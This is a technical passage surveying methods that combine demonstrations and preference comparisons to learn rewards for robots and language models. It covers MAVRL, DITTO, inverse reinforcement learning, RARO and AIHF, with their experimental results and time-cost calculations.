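Averaging separately trained rewards has a weakness, because their scales can differ. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) instead fits one reward function to all the feedback at once. It uses a separate probability formula for each kind of feedback and adds up the log-probabilities, as Bayes' rule requires. In a grid with a cliff, averaging separate models scored 55 and the joint fit scored 100, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores about 100.

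The feedback was again simulated, and the main budgets were unequal across feedback types. In the three grid tasks, the learner received one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 emergency stops. In Acrobot and CartPole, it received 4 demonstrations, 256 comparisons, 256 ratings and 64 emergency stops. In Lunar Lander, it received 32 demonstrations and 256 each of comparisons, ratings and emergency stops. The scores are averages over ten runs.

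| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Both | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 80.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 77.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 97.9 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 75.6 | 93.5 |

Combining comparisons with demonstrations outperformed the better of the two only in CartPole, though it brought the learned reward closer to the true one in two of the three grids. Combining all four kinds of feedback worked best in the grids, but that learner had 385 pieces of feedback, while a learner with demonstrations alone had one.

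Baur and colleagues therefore also ran a test that gave every combination the same number of feedback items, 64 in total, or 256 for Lunar Lander. They tuned the split between kinds of feedback for each combination. In two of the three grids, the full mixture did clearly worse than comparisons alone, scoring 53 against 70 in one and 46 against 75 in the other. In the third grid, the best pair was demonstrations with ratings, which scored 99. Much of the full mixture's advantage in the grids thus came from having more feedback, although certain pairs seem to complement each other. The scores also vary a lot between set-ups. In the cliff grid, demonstrations alone scored 80 with a single demonstration but 45 in the equal-count test, which allowed more.

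### One unreliable source among several

Baur and colleagues then made one kind of feedback much noisier than the learner assumed and left the others unchanged. When the comparisons were nearly random, the full mixture kept at least 90% of its score in the cliff and sparse grids. The score of a learner with only those comparisons fell from 59 to 47 in the cliff grid and from 80 to 20 in the sparse one. Noisy ratings and stops also did little harm to the mixture.

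By contrast, when the demonstrator acted almost at random but the learner assumed near-perfect play, the mixture's performance fell from 100 to 38 in the cliff grid and to 50 in the sparse one. Corrupting all four kinds of feedback at once was about as harmful as corrupting the demonstration alone. A single bad demonstration outweighed 64 sound comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops because it contains many actions, and each counts as strong evidence when the learner assumes a high β. Estimating the demonstrator's reliability before combining sources is therefore especially important.

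Combining sources also helped when the environment changed after training. As actions in the grids became more random, policies retrained on the combined reward lost less performance than policies that copied the demonstrations or were retrained on rewards from most single sources. In Lunar Lander with stronger gravity and wind, rewards learned from demonstrations alone also worked well.

### Counting minutes instead of queries

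The 5,000 comparisons that Christiano and colleagues priced took people about five hours, or 3.6 seconds each. In the robot arm study, DemPref also needed about 45 seconds to generate each question. A demonstration saves time if it is quicker than the comparisons it replaces. The table shows this calculation for the three simulated DemPref tasks, first assuming instant questions and then including the 45-second wait.

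| Task | Comparisons replaced | Longest worthwhile demonstration, no wait | With a 45-second wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 20 | 1 min 12 s | 16 min |
| Landing | 25 | 1 min 30 s | 20 min |
| Reaching | 10 | 36 s | 8 min |

A two-minute demonstration is therefore a poor use of time if questions appear instantly, but an excellent one if the person has to wait for them. These limits are approximate because 3.6 seconds is the pace for judging clips of one or two seconds, and longer trajectories take longer.

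The same calculation can reverse the ranking in the robot arm study. IRL used fewer queries, with 5 demonstrations against DemPref's one demonstration and 15 comparisons. DemPref is therefore faster if 15 comparisons take less time than four demonstrations. Without the wait, the comparisons take 54 seconds, so DemPref is faster if a demonstration takes more than about 14 seconds. With the wait, they take 12 minutes, and DemPref is faster only if a demonstration takes more than three minutes. Palan and colleagues report that training the arm took about 30 minutes of human time, but this total does not separate the two kinds of feedback.

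In LEOPARD's test on Half Cheetah, 512 comparisons led to almost the same score as 8 demonstrations. At 3.6 seconds each, the comparisons would take 31 minutes, so the demonstrations are quicker to collect if each takes less than about four minutes. But a person would have to control six joints at once to make this robot run, and might never manage it. In the cliff grid, by contrast, one demonstration beat 64 comparisons, which would take nearly four minutes. Anyone could steer through such a small grid with the arrow keys in less time than that.

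Demonstrations can take much longer to collect than the same number of comparisons. Answering 10,000 comparisons would take 10 hours, but if each demonstration took 30 seconds, 10,000 of them would take 83 hours.

Demonstrators also need time to learn the controls, so the first demonstration takes the longest. Time is an imperfect measure of effort. Although many people in the robot arm study found steering difficult, they did not rate DemPref as significantly easier than IRL (p = 0.30). Several complained about the wait, and one found it hard to tell what the comparisons were about.

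Given how long a demonstration and a comparison each take, a learner can request whichever gives more information per second. In the room with four trajectories, a demonstration gives as much information as two comparisons. At 3.6 seconds per comparison, a demonstration is therefore the better request only if the person can steer the robot round the rug in less than 7.2 seconds.

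## Experiments with language models

For a language model, a demonstration is an answer that a person writes to a prompt, and a comparison is a person's choice between two answers, usually both generated by the model. In the standard pipeline, developers use the written answers only for supervised fine-tuning, a form of behavioural cloning, and train the reward model only on the comparisons. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, ask why developers learn a reward only from comparisons when the same choice model can describe both kinds of data.

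### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) set the pattern for later work. OpenAI fine-tuned a model on about 13,000 prompts with written answers and trained a reward model on about 33,000 prompts with ranked answers. Labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, so each ranking contained 6 to 36 pairs. OpenAI then ran reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts without answers. People preferred the final model's answers to those of the model fine-tuned only on written answers.

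This does not show that a ranking is more useful than a written answer. The answers that labellers ranked came mostly from models already trained on the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning also started from such a model. The final model was therefore trained on both datasets, and also trained extensively on its own answers. No one tested what would have happened if the labellers had spent the ranking hours writing more answers.

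### Turning a few demonstrations into many comparisons

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, came closer to a direct test. Their method, DITTO, teaches a model to write as one particular person would, from fewer than ten examples:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the person's examples.
2. Have the model write several answers to each of the same prompts.
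3. Rank every example above every model answer, and answers from later versions of the model above answers from earlier ones.
4. Train the model on pairs from this ranking with direct preference optimisation (DPO), then return to step 2.

With seven examples, ten answers per prompt and four rounds, the model writes 280 answers. Each forms a pair with the person's own example, and pairs of answers from different rounds add another 4,200. The person has judged none of these pairs, so all the information about their preferences still comes from the seven examples and the assumption that the person does the task better than the model, which LEOPARD also makes for robots. Ranking later versions of the model above earlier ones is less secure. Shaikh and colleagues found that the model tended to improve from round to round, but this is not guaranteed. Only 10% of the pairs in each training batch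 depend on that ranking.

DITTO was tested on 20 authors, ten who wrote emails and blog posts and ten who wrote news articles, with seven training examples for each author. Training started from Mistral 7B, a small open model. GPT-4 was given a real text by the author and picked which of two generated texts was closer to it. The table gives each method's win rate, averaged over the methods it was compared with.

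| Method | Emails and blog posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no examples | 27.3% | 18.1% |
| Mistral, examples in the prompt | 46.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 31.9% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4, examples in the prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.8% | 73.9% |
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% |

SPIN, an earlier method, also ranks demonstrations above the model's own answers, but it was designed for thousands of demonstrations. It replaces the reference model after every round. When Shaikh and colleagues did the same with DITTO, its win rate on the emails and blog posts fell from 70% to 46%, probably because the model overfitted the few examples.

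DITTO's average lead over fine-tuning was about 12 percentage points, but results varied widely between individual authors. On emails and blog posts, DITTO came first or tied for first for only five of the ten authors, and its lead over GPT-4 with examples was not statistically significant. Extra examples brought diminishing returns. Using three examples instead of one raised the win rate by 12%, and using seven instead of one raised it by 15%.

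Shaikh and colleagues also ran a study with 16 people, since a language model may judge style differently from a person who might send the email. Each participant chose four email-writing tasks and wrote two emails for each of two tasks. They could start from a GPT-4 draft, and often changed nearly half of it. For the other two tasks, they compared emails from five methods without knowing which method produced each one. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, fine-tuning 55.5%, GPT-4 with the examples in its prompt 51.6%, GPT-4 with a prompt the participant had written and refined 46.9%, and GPT-4 without help 27.3%. Participants' own prompts scored low even though many participants were doctoral students used to prompting language models, so it seems they could show what they wanted more easily than describe it.

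### Five hundred comparisons against four demonstrations

Shaikh and colleagues then compared demonstrations directly with preference judgments. One author supplied all the data, writing four demonstrations and judging 500 pairs of answers from Mistral. Training Mistral with DPO on all 500 pairs gave worse results than training with DITTO on the four demonstrations. The DPO results improved when the pairs came from a copy of Mistral already fine-tuned on those demonstrations, but they were still worse than DITTO's.

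Much of this is because both answers in each pair came from Mistral. Its answers all sounded like a chatbot's, so the author could pick the one closer to their own writing, but neither was close. Similarly, if every path crosses the rug, a person's choices among the paths cannot show whether they mind crossing it. A demonstration can include behaviour that the model would almost never produce. Comparisons became more useful after fine-tuning on the demonstrations because the new pairs were closer to the author's style.

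The test put comparisons at an avoidable disadvantage. DITTO generated fresh answers as the model changed, while the 500 pairs came from a fixed model, and Christiano and colleagues had already found that collecting all comparisons at the start can spoil the learned reward. DITTO's own win rate dropped from 70% to 57% when it drew all its answers at the start, so some of its advantage may come from the fresh answers and not from the demonstrations. The result also rests on one person, who helped design the method, and on 20 pairs of outputs for each setting.

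Even so, the gap in effort is large. If judging two emails takes 20 seconds, 500 judgements take nearly three hours. Four demonstrations would be quicker unless each took more than about 40 minutes to write.

### A reward from written answers

DITTO never builds a separate reward model. Other groups do, by applying inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to the written answers. They look for the reward r that maximises

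E[log π_r(y | x)] over the demonstrations,

where π_r, as in the derivation of DPO, is the best policy under r with a KL penalty of strength η for departing from π_ref. The gradient has the same form as in maximum entropy IRL:

(1/η) (E_demonstrations[∇r(x, y)] − E_{π_r}[∇r(x, y)]).

Training raises the reward for the person's text and lowers it for the model's. In practice, the algorithm alternates between updating the reward and training the policy on it, and uses the current policy's answers in place of those from π_r. An unknown environment is one of the usual obstacles to IRL, but here the environment is known exactly, because adding a word to a text always gives the same longer text.

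Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, used this approach on a model with 1 billion parameters that summarised Reddit posts and on a 7-billion-parameter chat model. It compared favourably with both fine-tuning and SPIN on the same demonstrations, according to ChatGPT's verdicts and standard benchmarks. They also bound the error from having only a finite set D of demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured objective differs from the true one by at most

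(C_r − C_p) √(ln(2/δ) / (2|D|)),

where rewards lie between 0 and C_r, and C_p is the lowest log-probability that the reference model gives to any answer. The constant is large. If C_r is 10 and C_p is −500, which is plausible for an answer of a few hundred words, 10,000 demonstrations guarantee an error below about 7 with 95% confidence. The bound also has no term for the size of the reward model, so it describes a reward fixed in advance better than one fitted to the same data.

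It is not obvious why learning a reward from demonstrations should beat fine-tuning on them. If the reward model can assign any number to any answer, π_r can match any distribution that π_ref does not rule out. The distribution that makes the demonstrations most likely is then their own, which fine-tuning also aims to match. With 64 demonstrations of A, 24 of B, 9 of C and 3 of D, both methods produce A 64% of the time. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that fine-tuning is a special case of an IRL method, so a fine-tuned model already contains an implicit reward for every word. They extracted that reward, trained the model further on it, and got better results on instruction-following benchmarks than from fine-tuning alone. Since the demonstrations were the same, the improvement has to come from how the training uses them.

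The classical argument for preferring IRL to cloning is that copying errors compound, so the loss in performance can grow with the square of the task's length. Zeng, Viano and colleagues repeat this argument, but they also cite a recent result that the guarantees for cloning need not get worse with length if training minimises its loss exactly. Real training does not minimise it exactly, and they know of no study of how much that matters. The argument therefore gives only moderate support to IRL for language models.

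### When the learned reward beats fine-tuning

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) presents RARO, a method in which one language model plays two roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and gives an answer. As the critic, it compares that answer with an expert's and judges which is the expert's, or declares a tie. The critic is rewarded for judging correctly, and the policy is rewarded when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, with partial rewards for ties.

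Cai and colleagues trained each method on the same demonstrations for each of three tasks. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. In DeepMath, it solves general mathematics problems. In the third task, it writes poems, which GPT-5 compares with an expert's.

| Method | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Wins against expert poems, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
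| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Repeated DPO, expert above model | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | Not possible |

The demonstrations contained the experts' answers but not their reasoning, so fine-tuning trained the model to answer immediately. In mathematics, the fine-tuned model did no better than the original. Proper fine-tuning would require summing the probability of the expert's answer over every line of reasoning that could lead to it, which is impractical. RARO needs only a judgement on the answer, so the model can find its own reasoning.

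The results for different lengths of reasoning support this explanation. In Countdown, fine-tuning stayed at 40.7% however many tokens (words or parts of words) the model could use. Training with RARO's learned reward did worse than fine-tuning when the limit was 256 tokens (33.1%) but better when it was 4,096 (61.3%).

Repeated DPO, which like DITTO ranks the expert's answer above the model's, did not beat fine-tuning in any column of the table. This suggests that a method that can imitate a person's email style may not work for mathematics. RARO's advantage over fine-tuning depends on two of its components. On DeepMath with the 1.5B model, RARO scored 41.3% and fine-tuning 35.7%. Removing the store of earlier answers that keeps the critic from forgetting lowered RARO's score to 35.4%, and removing the critic's reasoning lowered it to 35.9%, so either change brought it down roughly to the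 level of fine-tuning. RARO also takes much more computing than fine-tuning, because the model has to generate and judge answers throughout training.

After training, the learned critic can also pick one of several answers to the same question by comparing them in a knockout tournament. With 16 answers per question, this raised the 1.5B model's accuracy on DeepMath to 53.6%. But like any reward model, the critic may favour a feature such as shortness only because the expert answers happen to share it.

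Other researchers start from expert solutions that include the reasoning. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward that can score a whole solution, part of it or each token, and can also help pick the best of several solutions or locate a mistake. *rePIRL* (2026) likewise uses IRL to learn a reward for the steps of a solution. A model fine-tuned on such solutions can learn to copy their reasoning, so if RARO's lead over fine-tuning comes mostly from the lack of reasoning in its demonstrations, a learned reward should have a smaller advantage here.

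### One reward from both kinds of data

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, fit a single reward to written answers and comparisons together. Their method, AIHF, maximises

w₁ E[log π_r(y | x)] + E[log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))],

where the first average runs over the demonstrations and the second over the comparisons, and w₁ sets the weight of the demonstrations. Apart from this weight, it adds up log-probabilities as MAVRL does.

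The standard pipeline also uses both datasets, but Li and colleagues show that it combines them differently. In a simple case with a fixed list of answers, it in effect learns one reward from each dataset and adds the two, regardless of how much data each contains. Suppose there are two answers, A and B, with 100 demonstrations, 73 of which are A, and three comparisons, two of which favour B. The demonstrations give A a lead of log(73/27) ≈ 0.99, and the comparisons give B a lead of log 2 ≈ 0.69. Adding the two rewards leaves A ahead by about 0.30, so the pipeline produces A 57% of the time. AIHF pools the evidence and produces A in 74 out of 103 cases, or 72%, which is close to the 73% in the demonstrations alone.

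Pooling the datasets gives a better estimate of how often the person would choose A, but developers usually care more about getting the best answer than about reproducing the person's choices. If both datasets favoured A by 73% to 27%, the pipeline, which adds the two rewards, would produce A 88% of the time, while AIHF, which pools the data, would produce it 73% of the time. Adding the rewards is harmful mainly when one of them is unreliable.

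In tests with a 1-billion-parameter model and 10,000 demonstrations, a separate public reward model scored the answers.

| Method | 5,000 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| SPIN | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Standard pipeline | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| AIHF | 1.17 | 1.19 |

AIHF did better with 5,000 comparisons than the pipeline did with 10,000. But Li and colleagues took the demonstrations from the preferred answers in a comparison dataset, not from answers that people had written, so each had already won a comparison. The experiment shows a better way to combine demonstrations and comparisons, but it doesn't show which kind of data is more useful.

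Li and colleagues used AIHF to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 208,000 demonstrations and 61,000 comparisons. They lacked the hardware to run the full method at this size, so they replaced its reinforcement learning step with a version of DPO. The resulting model averaged 64.8% on six benchmarks, compared with 63.2% for DPO and 59.5% for the fine-tuned model they both started from. More than half of the lead over DPO came from a single benchmark, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. In a separate test of the reward models on a public benchmark, adding demonstrations raised accuracy on reasoning from 69% to 77% but made little difference to chat or safety.

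Their experiments with simulated robots show more clearly where demonstrations help. For a running robot, the demonstrations earned a true reward of about 11,600 on average, the preferred clips 9,400 and the rejected clips 7,200. A reward model trained only on the clips therefore had no examples of behaviour as good as the demonstrations, just as the 500 comparisons of emails did not include the behaviour that mattered. The standard pipeline started from a policy that had copied the demonstrations and failed to improve on it, while AIHF started from a random policy and overtook it.

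### Present use of the two kinds of data

The 2026 tutorial by Zeng and colleagues still presents InstructGPT's sequence of stages as the standard process. One reason it gives for using both demonstrations and comparisons is that good written answers are typically more expensive to obtain than comparisons. The expert who writes the answers is sometimes a stronger language model instead of a person.

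Cai and colleagues, by contrast, consider comparisons slow and expensive to collect, whereas many fields already have plenty of expert answers, such as highly rated posts on Stack Exchange. Both views can be right, depending on whether the developer has to commission new data. If so, comparisons are usually cheaper. A developer who can use existing text gets demonstrations almost for free, while comparisons of that text with the model's current answers would still have to be collected.

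For mathematics and programming, a program can check the final answer or run the code, and developers train the model directly on the result, so neither demonstrations nor preference comparisons now have to supply the main reward. Zeng and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A version trained only on such checks solved problems well but wrote poorly and mixed languages within an answer. DeepSeek therefore used automatic checks early in training, then fine-tuning and human preferences in the final stages to improve the writing.
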